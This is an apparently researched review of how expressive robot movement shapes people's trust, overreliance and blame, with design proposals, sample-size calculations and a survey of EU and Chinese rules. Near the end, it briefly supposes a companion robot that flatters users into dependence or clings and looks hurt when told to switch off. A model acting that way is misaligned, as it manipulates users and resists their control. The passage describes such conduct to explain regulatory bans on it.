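| Speech | None | Conversation throughout |
| Task | Searching, then puzzles with right answers | Choosing survival items and ranking paintings |
| Sample | 80 students, 57 of them women | 50 men |
| Measure of reliance | Wrong answers copied | Decisions changed to match its suggestion |

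The kind of error is the most promising explanation. The dog failed at its own job but kept paying attention to the student. Pepper nodded and made eye contact, but it also interrupted people and asked them to repeat themselves, which made it seem inattentive. People may forgive an attentive robot's practical failure because it still seems to be on their side, but nods and eye contact probably can't make up for inattention. Pepper's errors were also mostly mental, and *Cognitive Trust in HRI* cites an experiment by Salem and others in which a robot's mental errors, such as forgetting someone's preferences, damaged people's opinion of it more than clumsy navigation did.

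Timing is another possible explanation, but the evidence on it is mixed. The same paper describes work by Desai and others in which trust fell further when a reliable robot became unreliable than when a robot had failed all along, which would put Pepper at a disadvantage. But it also cites Xu and Howard, who found that errors at the beginning caused a lasting loss of trust, while robots that started well tended to keep people's trust. By that finding, the dog should have lost more trust.

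The robots' speech and bodies may both matter. People could hear Pepper's illogical reasons, whereas a robot dog that stands beside the wrong cube gives no reasons, so people can imagine sensible ones. People may also expect less of a dog than of a humanoid that talks, though the researchers chose this dog because it looked advanced enough to raise expectations. The effect of the sample's gender mix is harder to assess because neither experiment was designed to compare men with women.

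The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Copying the dog's wrong answers is overreliance. Pepper influenced preferences, which can't be wrong, so its loss of influence is weak evidence about whether the men would still accept a wrong factual answer from it. Both results are also fragile, because one rests on a contrast at p = 0.05 and the other on an exploratory analysis, so there may be no conflict to explain.

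An experiment could settle this by varying whether Pepper is attentive or still and whether its errors are practical or rude, then testing whether people follow its wrong advice. Each of four groups would see one combination, then solve the same new puzzles with Pepper's advice, half of it wrong. A fifth group would solve the puzzles alone to show how often people choose those wrong answers without advice. Pepper's words and advice would be the same in the attentive and still versions.

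If the kind of error explains the conflict, attentive movement should lead people to copy more wrong answers after practical failures and fewer after rude ones. If Pepper's body or speech explains it, attentive movement should not protect Pepper's influence after either kind of error. To test timing, the researchers would run a second version in which Pepper works well for two sessions before failing.

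The number of people needed in each of the four groups, for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of d standard deviations, is about

n = (5.6/d)²

Detecting an interaction as large as the one in the dog experiment (0.96) would take 34 people per group, or 136 in all. Detecting one half as large would take 136 per group, or 544 in all. As an easier first step, the Pepper researchers could add puzzles with wrong advice to the end of their existing procedure, and the dog researchers could have their dog do two good searches before a bad one.

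## Who gets the blame when an expressive robot fails

Suppose a household robot nods attentively and then brings the wrong medicine. The owner might blame the robot, the company that made it, their own vague instructions, or an operator controlling the robot from another room. Some critics worry that expressive movement makes the robot seem responsible and so reduces the blame its makers receive. But people could blame the robot more without blaming its makers less.

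Blaming one party more doesn't have to mean blaming another less. If an apprentice leaves a gas tap open, people can blame the apprentice severely and the employer just as severely for poor supervision. When researchers ask participants to rate each party on its own scale, the robot's blame can rise while nobody else's falls. When participants have to divide 100 points among the parties, any point they give the robot is one they can't give to someone else.

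### A toy dropped and a toy thrown away

In *When robots appear to have a mind*, van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019) used a robot's movement to change how much people blamed it. They showed 63 people seven short videos in which NAO, a small humanoid robot, failed at a task. In one, NAO was supposed to put a toy giraffe in a box. Half the participants saw NAO drop the giraffe on the way, as if it lacked the ability. The other half saw NAO grasp the giraffe properly and then throw it away, as if it couldn't be bothered.

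The idea comes from psychologist Bernard Weiner's theory of how people judge each other. People feel sorry for a student who works hard and fails a test, but they lose patience with one who fails after partying, because effort seems to be under the student's control and ability doesn't.

| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Apparent lack of ability | Apparent lack of effort | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2.12 | 2.80 | < 0.001 |
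| Disappointment | 1.18 | 1.53 | 0.003 |
| Blame | 1.55 | 2.04 | 0.019 |

The giraffe ended up outside the box in both cases, but NAO's movements made this look like an accident when the giraffe slipped and a choice when NAO threw it. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how angry they were with the robot or how willing they were to help it, sell it or put it away.

Even the throwing robot got little blame, as its score of 2.04 is near the bottom of the scale. The researchers compared blame and nine other responses separately, and a standard correction for ten comparisons would lower the significance threshold to 0.005. The difference in disappointment would still be significant at that threshold, but the difference in blame would not.

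People who saw more agency in the robot also blamed it more (r = 0.82). When the researchers adjusted for agency, the difference in blame between the groups disappeared, which fits Weiner's theory. But it also disappeared when they adjusted for how predictable the robot seemed. Few people expect a robot to throw a toy, so participants may have been reacting to the surprise.

The result applies only partly to expressive movement, because throwing a toy is a different act from dropping it. A closer test would have NAO drop the giraffe in both versions, after watching its hands in one and looking idly around the room in the other. Van der Woerdt and Haselager worried that owners and developers might distance themselves from harm if people blamed robots, but they asked participants only about the robot.

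### Accidents and intentions

People also weigh intentions differently for humans and machines. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, analysed answers from 625 people in Britain who had read nine short stories about someone called Alice. Alice was either a human or a machine, and the machine's description gave it more or less agency and more or less capacity to feel. Participants rated how harmful, how intentional and how wrong each action was. The researchers then fitted the formula

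wrongness = a + bH + cI + dHI

where H is perceived harm and I perceived intention, both from 0 to 1. For a human Alice, a, b, c and d were 0.161, 0.204, 0.372 and 0.226. For a machine they were 0.199, 0.334, 0.216 and 0.158, so harm counted for more and intention for less.

For a serious accident (H = 0.9, I = 0.1), the formula gives a wrongness of 0.40 for a human and 0.54 for a machine. For a malicious act that does little harm (H = 0.1, I = 0.9), it gives 0.54 for a human and 0.44 for a machine. Describing the machine as having more agency moved people's judgments of it towards the human pattern, but describing it as able to feel did not.

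If expressive movement works like those descriptions, people will care more about whether a robot seemed to act on purpose. An obvious accident might then seem less wrong when an expressive robot causes it, while anything that looks deliberate would seem worse. This is an extrapolation from written stories to movement, and from judgments of wrongness to blame.

### When it isn't clear whose fault it was

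The NAO robot was clearly the one that failed to put the giraffe in the box, but at home a failure could come from the robot, the owner's instructions, or both.

Kim and Hinds compared autonomous and non-autonomous robots in 2006. According to Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, people gave the autonomous robot more blame and more credit, even when its autonomous behaviour contributed nothing directly to the task. This could extend to a lamp's startles and glances, which also do nothing for the task. However, Van der Woerdt and Haselager point out that Kim and Hinds measured responsibility for a task, meaning who was in charge of it, rather than moral responsibility.

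Kawai and colleagues designed an experiment in which no one was obviously to blame for a failure. Forty-eight young adults in Japan each played a ten-round game against a person, a small robot and a computer. In each round, each player chose whether to take money or give it up. If one took and the other gave, the taker got 100 yen and the giver got 20. If both gave, neither got anything, and if both took, each lost 10. The researchers told the players, falsely, that earlier players had averaged 500 yen.

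The partner always took in six rounds and gave in four, in random order. A player who took every time earned 4 × 100 − 6 × 10 = 340 yen, and one who gave every time earned 6 × 20 = 120. Without guessing the partner's moves, nobody could expect to get near 500, so the script itself caused the players' disappointment. Even so, after playing the robot they rated their own responsibility for the shortfall at 4.33 out of 7 and the robot's at 3.02. The questionnaire covered only the player and the robot, so players couldn't blame the people who had programmed the robot.

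Players who saw more capacity to feel in the robot held it more responsible compared with themselves (r = 0.34), while those who saw more agency in it held it less responsible (r = −0.43). The agency result is the reverse of what happened with the giraffe. Kawai and colleagues explain that when the cause is unclear, people doubt that an intelligent robot was at fault and blame themselves.

If that is right, an expressive robot's apparent ability could shift blame to its owner. Someone who gets the wrong medicine from a robot that looks competent and attentive may conclude that they asked for the wrong one. The evidence is only correlational, though, and people who had decided the robot played badly may have rated its intelligence lower as a result. Kawai and colleagues also note that Japanese people tend to blame themselves for failures, so the pattern may differ elsewhere.

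Na and Choi found that when a robot blamed the user for a problem, it triggered a self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for success and blame others for failure. Users had a worse experience even if their own misunderstanding had caused the problem. This gives companies a commercial reason to build robots that look sorry. A robot that hangs its head may also lead its owner to blame the robot rather than the company, but nobody seems to have tested that.

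### Teammates with human faces

Human-likeness might also reduce blame. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, had 31 people guide on-screen aircraft to safety with advice from an artificial teammate. The teammate had either a human-like face and a spoken greeting or a silent, machine-like picture. One, two or three stars showed its military rank. All the teammates gave wrong advice at the same rate.

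Participants blamed the lowest-ranking teammate less when it was human-like than when it was machine-like, by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale, but only in hard missions. Human-likeness made no significant difference at the other two ranks. Averaged over all the published conditions, blame was 3.25 for human-like teammates and 3.14 for machine-like ones, so human-likeness did not generally reduce blame.

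The effect of rank is doubtful too. When Gall and Stanton asked whether each teammate seemed more like a leader or a follower, the stars made no significant difference to the answers (p = 0.92). Participants may have barely noticed the rank, although one person who was lenient with junior teammates described them as "least experienced". The faces were also out of sight during the missions, so the study is weak evidence about movement. At most it suggests that people may be more lenient with a robot that looks junior. A small, clumsy-looking household robot might benefit from that leniency, and its maker might choose the look for that reason.

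### Whether the people behind the robot get less blame

None of these experiments covered the people behind the robot. *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) covered those responsible for using it safely. In the first of its three experiments, 145 people read short accounts of accidents, such as one in which a metal rod pierced a factory worker's shoulder. Each account came in two versions, identical except that one called the machine an "autonomous robot" and the other called it a "machine". Participants rated the machine's agency and blame on seven-point scales, and also how much they blamed the manager in charge of safety.

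The word "robot" raised agency by 0.27 points and blame on the robot by 0.29. Blame on the manager rose by 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.15, so any drop was probably no more than 0.08, much smaller than the robot's increase. This is good evidence that people don't divide a fixed amount of blame between the robot and the manager.

A second experiment, with 143 people, repeated the result for the machine (0.30 for agency and 0.35 for blame). It found no difference in perceived capacity to feel, which was close to zero under either label. People therefore blamed robots more without thinking that robots had feelings.

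In the third experiment, 282 people read a story in which an armed humanoid robot fired its gun during a raid and a girl died. Some read a version in which the robot was more sophisticated, with better sensors, better planning and less human oversight.

| Blame, from 1 to 7 | Less sophisticated robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
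| Technical operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

Only the blame assigned to the robot changed significantly. This test is weaker than the first because different people read the two versions. With about 140 readers per version, the data are compatible with the operator's blame falling by roughly half a point, almost as much as the robot's rose.

The answer also depends on whether we compare absolute blame or shares of blame, which a court would use to divide compensation by percentages. If the bottom of the scale counts as zero, the robot's share of the total rose from 20% to 25% and the two humans' combined share fell from 80% to 75%, although people were hardly more lenient towards the humans.

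Dawtry and Callan varied a label and a list of capabilities, not movement. They didn't ask about the robot's designers or programmers, and they recommend that future studies do.

Research on self-driving cars does examine how much people blame manufacturers. Dawtry and Callan describe an experiment by Li and others in which people blamed an autonomous car more than an ordinary one for an accident, but blame increased most for the manufacturer and the government.

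Gall and Stanton suggest why that might not apply to expressive robots. They argue that a car has no human features, so people blame the humans who built it. If so, a robot with a face and lively gestures could attract blame that would otherwise go to its makers. This is the most direct argument for the critics' second claim, but it is an interpretation of other people's results, and Gall and Stanton's own participants rated only their teammates.

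The evidence closest to testing it comes from *Adults’ Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness* (Gary, 2014), a doctoral dissertation about credit for success. In one study, 80 people watched a video in which a student designed a miniature rock garden with help from Robovie, a humanoid robot. Half had read that Robovie spoke, moved and directed its gaze by itself while an experimenter in a hidden room only monitored the recording. The others had read that the experimenter controlled Robovie's speech, movement and gaze.

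| Credit for overall contribution, from 0 to 6 | Described as acting by itself | Described as remotely controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Robovie | 3.53 | 1.83 |
| Robovie's designer or programmer | 4.23 | 3.18 |
| Hidden experimenter | 0.85 | 4.13 |
| Student | 4.90 | 4.55 |

Robovie and its designer gained credit together. When asked whose names should go on an award, about three quarters of participants included both or neither. People seem to have reasoned that if a robot does something clever by itself, someone must have built it well.

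The four ratings add up to about the same total in both columns, 13.5 and 13.7, so credit shifted between parties. The hidden experimenter lost credit to the robot and its designer, but the designer did not lose credit to the robot. It is uncertain whether blame would shift the same way, because people can easily see a designer's contribution to a success but may see a failure as something the robot did against its designer's wishes.

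### Who deserves the blame

Philosophers ask a different question from the experimenters, namely who deserves blame, not who gets it. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, summarise the argument for a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame. It has three steps:

1. If an AI system really makes its own decisions, its owner, user and programmer did not intend the harm, didn't know it would happen and couldn't control the system once it was in use. Blaming them would be unjust.
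2. The system can't take the blame either, because it isn't the kind of thing that can act competently in moral matters. A traffic jam can make someone late, but nobody can hold it to account.
3. So nobody is left to blame.

Alex Leveringhaus, who doubts that such gaps exist, responds to the first step by arguing that someone who knowingly uses a risky system is responsible for what it causes, even without foreseeing the particular harm. This response seems especially strong for expressive movement. A company may be unable to predict what its robot will do in every home, but it decides that the robot should nod, lean in and look confident, and it can test the effects of those movements before selling the robot. If the robot's confident manner leads an owner to accept the wrong medicine, then at most there would be no one responsible for the robot's mistake, but the company would still be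 responsible for the owner's misplaced trust.

Madeleine Clare Elish has the opposite worry, that too much blame falls on one person. In 2019 she described a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that collapses to absorb the force of a crash. The nearest human operator is held responsible for a failure he or she had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it. Dawtry and Callan's third experiment fits this description. Readers blamed the technical operator about as much when the robot had less human oversight, even though the operator had less control over what it did.

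People may place blame more carefully than both worries assume. Stuart and Kneer had 513 people read about a human, an organisation or a robot that knowingly risked serious harm. Readers judged all three about equally wrong and blameworthy, so they didn't share the philosophers' view that blaming a robot is absurd. But they blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once someone has been hurt, people sense that blaming the robot would let the responsible humans escape blame.

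In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the machine's share of the blame, using generative AI rather than a robot. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide 100% of the fault for an accident among the victim, the company that ran the AI system, the person who used it, and the system itself. They then told the jurors that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

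At first, 36% of the jurors gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. One of them, who assigned 65% of the fault to a system that had deleted a business's data, declined to blame the company because "it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". This juror shifted blame from the company to the AI system, as critics fear people will.

Once jurors could no longer assign fault to the AI system, the company took on less than all of the system's share in 71 of 97 cases (73%). Much of this could be simple rescaling, in which everyone else's share rises in proportion. One juror first gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%. Rescaling would have given the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%, but the juror settled on 25%, 30% and 45%, so the company's share fell. By this stricter measure, blame shifted away from the company in 26 of 95 cases (27%).

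Jurors who saw more mind in the AI systems they used every day assigned only slightly more fault to the AI system they were judging, and the correlations were not statistically significant (0.12 for agency and 0.11 for capacity to feel). This is some evidence against the idea that machines attract blame by appearing to have minds. But the jurors were judging from written accounts, and the systems had no body and made no gestures.

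The law can keep responsibility with a company whoever the public blames. Nguyen and colleagues point out that American law makes an employer take on an employee's whole share of liability, and a court could treat an AI system the same way. The European Union is bringing in strict liability for AI products released from 9 December 2026, so victims won't have to prove negligence. Public blame would still affect who gets sued or boycotted and whether owners complain, since an owner who thinks "the robot was having a bad day" may never contact the company.

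### Robots with a hidden driver

Remote operation adds another person who could be at fault, but people can only blame an operator they know about. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019) describes an experiment in which 164 people read about workplace accidents involving a person and a robot. Participants usually blamed the person if told that the person was operating the robot, and usually blamed the robot if told that it was autonomous and the person was only monitoring it. If a company hides its operators, people could therefore blame the robot for an operator's mistake.

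People can't easily tell whether a person or an AI model is controlling a robot. *Ghost-in-the-Loop* lets either one control the same humanoid. In a preliminary study with 50 people, *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026) found that participants often struggled to tell which was in control during short interactions. Someone who misjudges this may also misjudge what the robot can do. In the experiment for *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026), viewers of 12 videos judged whether a person was controlling the robot and which other tasks it could do.

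Gary's video illustrates the effect of hiding an operator, because two experimenters in a hidden room controlled Robovie throughout, one handling its gaze and movement and the other its speech. Participants who believed that Robovie acted by itself gave it a good deal of credit for the experimenters' work and gave them almost none. Gary told participants the truth afterwards, but a company that wanted to hide its operators would not.

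Another study in the dissertation suggests that how much agency people see in a robot depends most on whether they think it controls its own voice. Gary showed the same video to 303 people and varied which of Robovie's abilities they believed the experimenter controlled. People who believed that Robovie produced its own speech rated its agency at about 2.4 out of 6, against 1.5 for those who believed that the experimenter did. Beliefs about who controlled its movement or gaze made no significant difference. If a household robot talks by itself but a remote operator moves its arms, the owner may therefore blame the robot when the operator drops a glass. This is a prediction, because Gary measured agency in this study, not blame.

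Revealing an operator only after an accident could cause the opposite error. If people usually blame whoever was operating the robot, a company could point to an operator who had been struggling with a delayed video feed or a badly designed gripper. The operator, who might be a poorly paid contractor the owner had never heard of, would then be in Elish's crumple zone.

### The experiment that is missing

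No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary a robot's movement and measure how much people blame its designers. Ayaz and colleagues varied Pepper's expressiveness and included errors in their experiment, and they interpreted the brain activity as a reaction to social violations. But they measured trust and decisions, not whom the men blamed for the errors. Asking the men to rate how much blame Pepper, its builders and they themselves deserved would have taken a minute or two.

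Existing results support conflicting predictions about what such a question would show. On Gall and Stanton's account of driverless cars, people should shift blame from its makers to the expressive Pepper, because it gives them something humanlike to be annoyed with. If blame works like the credit in Gary's study, people should blame both the robot and its makers more. Dawtry and Callan's results suggest that people would blame the robot more and the humans about as much as before.

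## Design constraints that follow from the evidence

People interpret a robot's movement whether or not it was designed to be expressive, so designers mainly have to choose what the movement should depend on. The evidence supports five constraints on that choice, most of them indirectly. Only the robot dog experiment came close to comparing a robot that followed one of these constraints with one that violated it and counting the wrong answers people copied. Every constraint also involves a tradeoff, usually in speed or appeal.

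### Signals that depend on a measurement

A robot's expressive signals should depend on something it has measured, because people see a state in movement even when the state doesn't exist. Most viewers recognised hesitation in the arm that Bector and colleagues animated, although the researchers had set every pause by hand. A robot could, for example, hesitate when its vision system finds two labels almost equally likely, or nod only after it has recognised what someone said.

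Suppose a robot does 100 tasks, gets 10 wrong and hesitates before 20.

| | Hesitation at random | Hesitation that follows measured doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 20 tasks with hesitation | 2 (10%) | 8 (40%) |
| Errors in the other 80 tasks | 8 (10%) | 2 (2.5%) |

An owner who checks the robot's work whenever it hesitates does the same amount of checking in both cases, but catches two errors in the first and eight in the second. Developers can calculate these figures from a robot's logs without recruiting study participants, then drop any signal that doesn't predict errors.

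The experiments didn't test whether people make better decisions when the signals reflect the robot's actual uncertainty. A signal also can't be more reliable than the estimate behind it. If a vision system assigns high confidence to the wrong label, the arm will move confidently to the wrong bottle.

Applied strictly, the constraint rules out movements that express feelings, such as the happy bounce of Apple's lamp. That could make a product less appealing, since viewers rated the expressive lamp almost twice as highly as the functional one. A designer could keep the bounce by having the lamp do it only when it detects something specific, such as a finished task, though some owners would still interpret it as joy.

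### Doubt shown before the error

A warning is most useful while the person can still act on it. Bector and colleagues describe an experiment by van den Brule and others in which a robot gave nonverbal warning signals before it performed poorly. The signals improved the interaction and gave people more appropriate expectations of the robot. This directly supports warning people early, but it doesn't show whether they stopped following wrong advice.

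If the robot hesitates only when it has reason to, little time is lost: six extra seconds before 20 of every 100 tasks add up to two minutes. Looking less able may be a bigger drawback for the maker. In recent work that Bector and colleagues cite, observers associated a hesitant robot arm with lower competence and a lower chance of success. If the arm really is less likely to succeed, its hesitation has warned them correctly, but a company that judges its designs by competence ratings will see a worse score.

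Too many warnings can also teach people to ignore them. In the example above, the robot with measured doubt hesitated before 12 tasks that it then did correctly. If it hesitated less readily, it would give fewer false alarms but make more errors without warning. The right balance depends on how much harm an unnoticed error would do, so a robot that hands out medicines should hesitate more readily than one that folds towels.

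Movement is a vague warning, and about a quarter of Bector and colleagues' viewers mistook hesitation for fear. The researchers point out that the alternatives have weaknesses too, since phrases such as "almost certainly" match numerical probabilities only imperfectly and a display takes up attention people may need for the task. A sensible design would combine a pause to attract attention with a short sentence about what the robot is unsure of.

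General warnings don't seem to work well, since students copied the robot dog's wrong answers even after hearing that it was still in training. A warning about a specific decision might work better, but nobody has compared the two with an expressive robot.

### No more expression than ability

A robot's gestures can imply abilities. Looking at a page implies that the robot can see it, and scratching its head before acting implies that it is working something out. Designers should leave out gestures that imply abilities the robot lacks. They could check what a gesture implies by asking people which tasks they think the robot can do, as Cha and colleagues did.

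There is moderate evidence that expression makes a robot seem more capable, mainly when people have little clear information about its performance. The only evidence that this changes what people do is one borderline result from the robot dog experiment.

A less expressive robot will probably be less engaging, which matters most for companion robots because people buy them for engagement. People may also ignore a dull robot's correct advice. A robot could be lively in conversation and plain when it gives advice, but this compromise might not work, because the robot dog's manner outdoors seemed to influence students later, when it gave them advice. If liveliness has a lasting effect, designers would have to limit it in conversation too, at least in robots that give consequential advice.

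### Regret only after a repair

After a failure, a robot should not lower its head or make a sad face to regain trust unless it has corrected the fault. The experiment with the apologising robot dog is only weak evidence for this. The constraint is based more on the idea of calibrated trust, since people have no new reason to rely on a robot that still has the fault.

After a failure, a robot's record is a better basis for trust than an apology. An apology may help if one failure makes people trust the robot too little. For example, an owner who sees a robot drop a cup might stop using it for cups, although it carries 49 out of 50 safely. But an apology would have the same effect for a robot that drops one cup in three, whereas telling the owner the robot's record would restore trust only in the first robot.

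Under this constraint, a robot has to detect its error, change its plan and preferably succeed on a second attempt before it shows regret. This is slower than hanging its head immediately, and a robot that stands still after a failure may look broken. The robot could show at once that it has noticed the error, for example by looking at a dropped cup, because that gesture reflects something it has measured.

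### An operator people know about

Everyone near a robot should be able to tell when a person is controlling it remotely, because people often can't tell by watching. Remote control also weakens the first constraint, because an operator's hesitation reflects the operator's doubt and gives no information about the robot's own software. An owner who learned from this hesitation when to check the robot would be learning about the operator instead of the software.

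The evidence that people misjudge who is controlling a robot is moderately good, but the evidence that they then blame the wrong party comes mostly from written stories. A light that comes on only while a person is in control, along with a log that the owner can read, would be cheap to add. The main drawback is that people may like the robot less. Pepper seemed less sincere to participants who had seen the control room, and some owners won't want a stranger looking around their kitchen. That objection is a reason to tell them, because the operator can see the kitchen whether or not they know.

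### People overtrust plain robots too

Making robots plainer won't eliminate overreliance, since people in the evacuation and drone experiments relied heavily on plain machines too. Nor is a plain robot a safe default, because an arm that moves the same way whether or not it is sure gives people no warning. The first two constraints would add expression to many plain robots. The other three matter most for robots that people live with and like, a relationship the drone and evacuation experiments didn't study. For any robot, a developer needs to know how much wrong advice people follow and how much of that the robot's manner causes.

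### A test before release

A company could measure both before selling a robot. The test would compare two versions of the same machine:

1. One version uses all its expressive movements. The other makes only the movements its tasks require. Their voice, words, advice and timing are the same.
2. The company assigns people to a version at random and has them do ordinary tasks with the robot, which succeeds as often as it would in normal use.
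3. The robot then gives each person 20 pieces of advice, six of them wrong. The wrong advice is believable but can't cause real harm, and nobody finds out which advice was wrong until the end.
4. A third group makes the same decisions without a robot, to show how often people choose those wrong answers by themselves.

The main outcome to measure is overreliance. The company should also measure how often people reject correct advice, because otherwise a robot that everyone ignores would look safe. The test should use decisions like those the robot will advise on, such as how to sort dummy medicine packets, and pay people a little for good decisions. Repeating the test after a few weeks would show whether the effect fades.

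A robot should pass two tests. People should follow less than a fixed share of its wrong advice, and its expressive movement should not increase that share by more than a fixed margin. Both tests are needed because people could follow too much of a robot's wrong advice even if its movement has little effect on them. Both limits should be stricter where wrong advice does more harm.

### How many people the test needs

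Suppose people follow 40% of the still version's wrong advice and 55% of the expressive version's. If each person makes one decision, the number needed in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.40, p₂ is 0.55 and p̄ is their average, 0.475. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two terms in the numerator are 1.384 and 0.587, so n = 1.971²/0.0225, or about 173. Two groups would need 346 people.

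Asking each person for several decisions reduces this number, but by less than one might expect, because some people follow nearly everything and others almost nothing. If ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person and each person receives m pieces of wrong advice, the number per group becomes

n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m

| Wrong advice per person | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
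| 1 | 173 | 173 | 173 |
| 3 | 69 | 92 | 115 |
| 6 | 43 | 72 | 101 |
| 12 | 30 | 62 | 94 |
| No limit | 17 | 52 | 86 |

With six pieces of wrong advice and a correlation of 0.3, the two groups need about 144 people in total. Doubling the wrong advice to 12 pieces lowers that total by only 20. It also makes the session longer, and people who notice that the robot is often wrong will start to ignore it, which changes what the test measures. A pilot study can estimate the correlation. If it is 0.3, the robot dog experiment, with five wrong answers per student, would have needed about 76 students in each group to detect a rise of this size, but it had about 20.

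The analysis also has to account for the correlation between decisions made by the same person. With six decisions per person and ρ = 0.3, the variance of a group's average is 2.5 times what it would be if the decisions were independent. A company that treated them as independent would find a statistically significant effect about 21% of the time even if expression had no effect.

Testing both versions on the same people would reduce the number of participants further. If each version gave each person three pieces of wrong advice, the test would need roughly 173 × (1 − 0.3)/3, or 40 people in total. This assumes that expression affects everyone about equally and that the first version doesn't influence how people treat the second. The second assumption is doubtful because order mattered in the experiments with Pepper, and people who see both versions can guess the purpose of the test.

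Some people will choose the robot's wrong answer by chance, which makes the effect harder to detect. If people would choose that answer a quarter of the time without the robot, true rates of following of 40% and 55% would appear as 55% and 66%. With one decision per person, the test would need about 295 people per group. Designers can avoid most of this problem by choosing wrong answers that few people would pick unaided.

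These calculations are for detecting harm, but a company seeking approval has an incentive to find nothing, and the easiest way to find nothing is to recruit too few people. The burden should therefore be on the company to show that any increase is below the permitted margin, d. If the true rate is 40% for both versions, it needs about

n = 2.8² × 2 × 0.4 × 0.6/d²

people per group with one decision each. That is 167 for a margin of 15 percentage points, 376 for 10 and 1,505 for 5. With six decisions per person and ρ = 0.3, the figure for 10 points falls to about 157. Only a large company could afford the 5-point version for every product, so regulators might reserve it for robots that advise on health or money.

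### European law

No rule described here requires a test of this kind, and few mention expressive movement. The clearest mention is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety requirements for machinery. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt machines that have some autonomy and "self-evolving behaviour or logic" to respond to people appropriately, including through "gestures, facial expressions or body movement". The machines must also communicate to operators in a comprehensible way what they are going to do and why.

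The second duty is close to a legal requirement for legibility. A swing to the right can show which cup an arm is reaching for, but not why, so most machines will probably need words or a display as well. The provision doesn't require gestures to match the machine's internal state, but a gesture that misleads people about the machine's next action would be hard to reconcile with the duty to communicate planned actions.

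Two other requirements affect expressive movement indirectly. Control systems must not make such machines act outside their "defined task and movement space", so manufacturers have to include any flourish or detour in that definition. They must also consider the psychological stress that interaction with moving parts may cause, which could matter for an arm that shivers or retreats abruptly near a worker.

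The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to both the Northern Ireland Assembly and *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks. Until then an older directive applies. EUROGIP also reports that in July 2026 EU legislators moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and told the Commission to write them into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

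Home robots may be exempt from the provision on gestures. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover them. A robotic lamp might qualify, but it is less clear whether a household humanoid would.

The AI Act has two relevant articles, and neither mentions movement. Article 5(1)(a) bans selling, supplying or using AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by impairing their ability to decide so much that they make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The result must also be, or be likely to be, significant harm.

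The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and advise a narrow interpretation because the fines are so high.

The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly to notice and faint sounds or touches. A nod is easy to see, so a case against an expressive robot would more likely rest on deception or manipulation. Most such cases would fail because they involve no harm, as when someone copies a robot's answer to a shape puzzle. A robot whose caring manner led people to take the wrong medicine would be a more serious case. A release test comparing that robot with a still version would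 provide evidence of the causal link the Commission requires.

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to make sure people know that they are interacting with an AI system. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that legislators postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 but left the transparency duties unchanged. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots and robotic pets among the systems covered. According to the guidelines, the duty is meant partly to avoid overreliance and let people calibrate their trust.

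Providers don't have to tell people what is already obvious, and the Commission writes that visible mechanical parts make a machine's nature more obvious. It would limit the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", which would exclude a realistic robotic pet. One notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but companions that people may become attached to will probably need periodic reminders. The evidence on expressive movement suggests that such notices will help only a little, because participants were influenced by the attentiveness of the lamp and the dog even though they knew that both were machines.

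Article 50(1) requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but not when a human is operating the robot. Consumer law may fill part of this gap, since the Commission notes that traders may not mislead buyers about a product's main characteristics. A court would have to decide whether remote operation is one of those characteristics.

### Chinese rules and the standards in preparation

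Five Chinese government agencies issued interim measures specifically for human-like AI on 10 April 2026, and these took effect on 15 July. A Japanese law firm has translated them in full as the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. The measures list words, images, audio and video, followed by "etc.", as examples of how a service might do this. They don't mention movement, but they would probably cover a talking companion robot because of its speech.

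Several articles address the harms that critics of expressive robots fear. Providers may not flatter users so much that users become emotionally dependent, or manipulate them psychologically into unreasonable decisions. They must tell users that they are dealing with AI and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. They must also stop the service when a user asks, and may not prolong the interaction to obstruct this. A robot that clung to its owner or looked hurt on hearing "switch off" might break that rule. Providers must assess a service's safety before launching it, but the listed topics don't include how often people follow wrong advice. Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $28,000).

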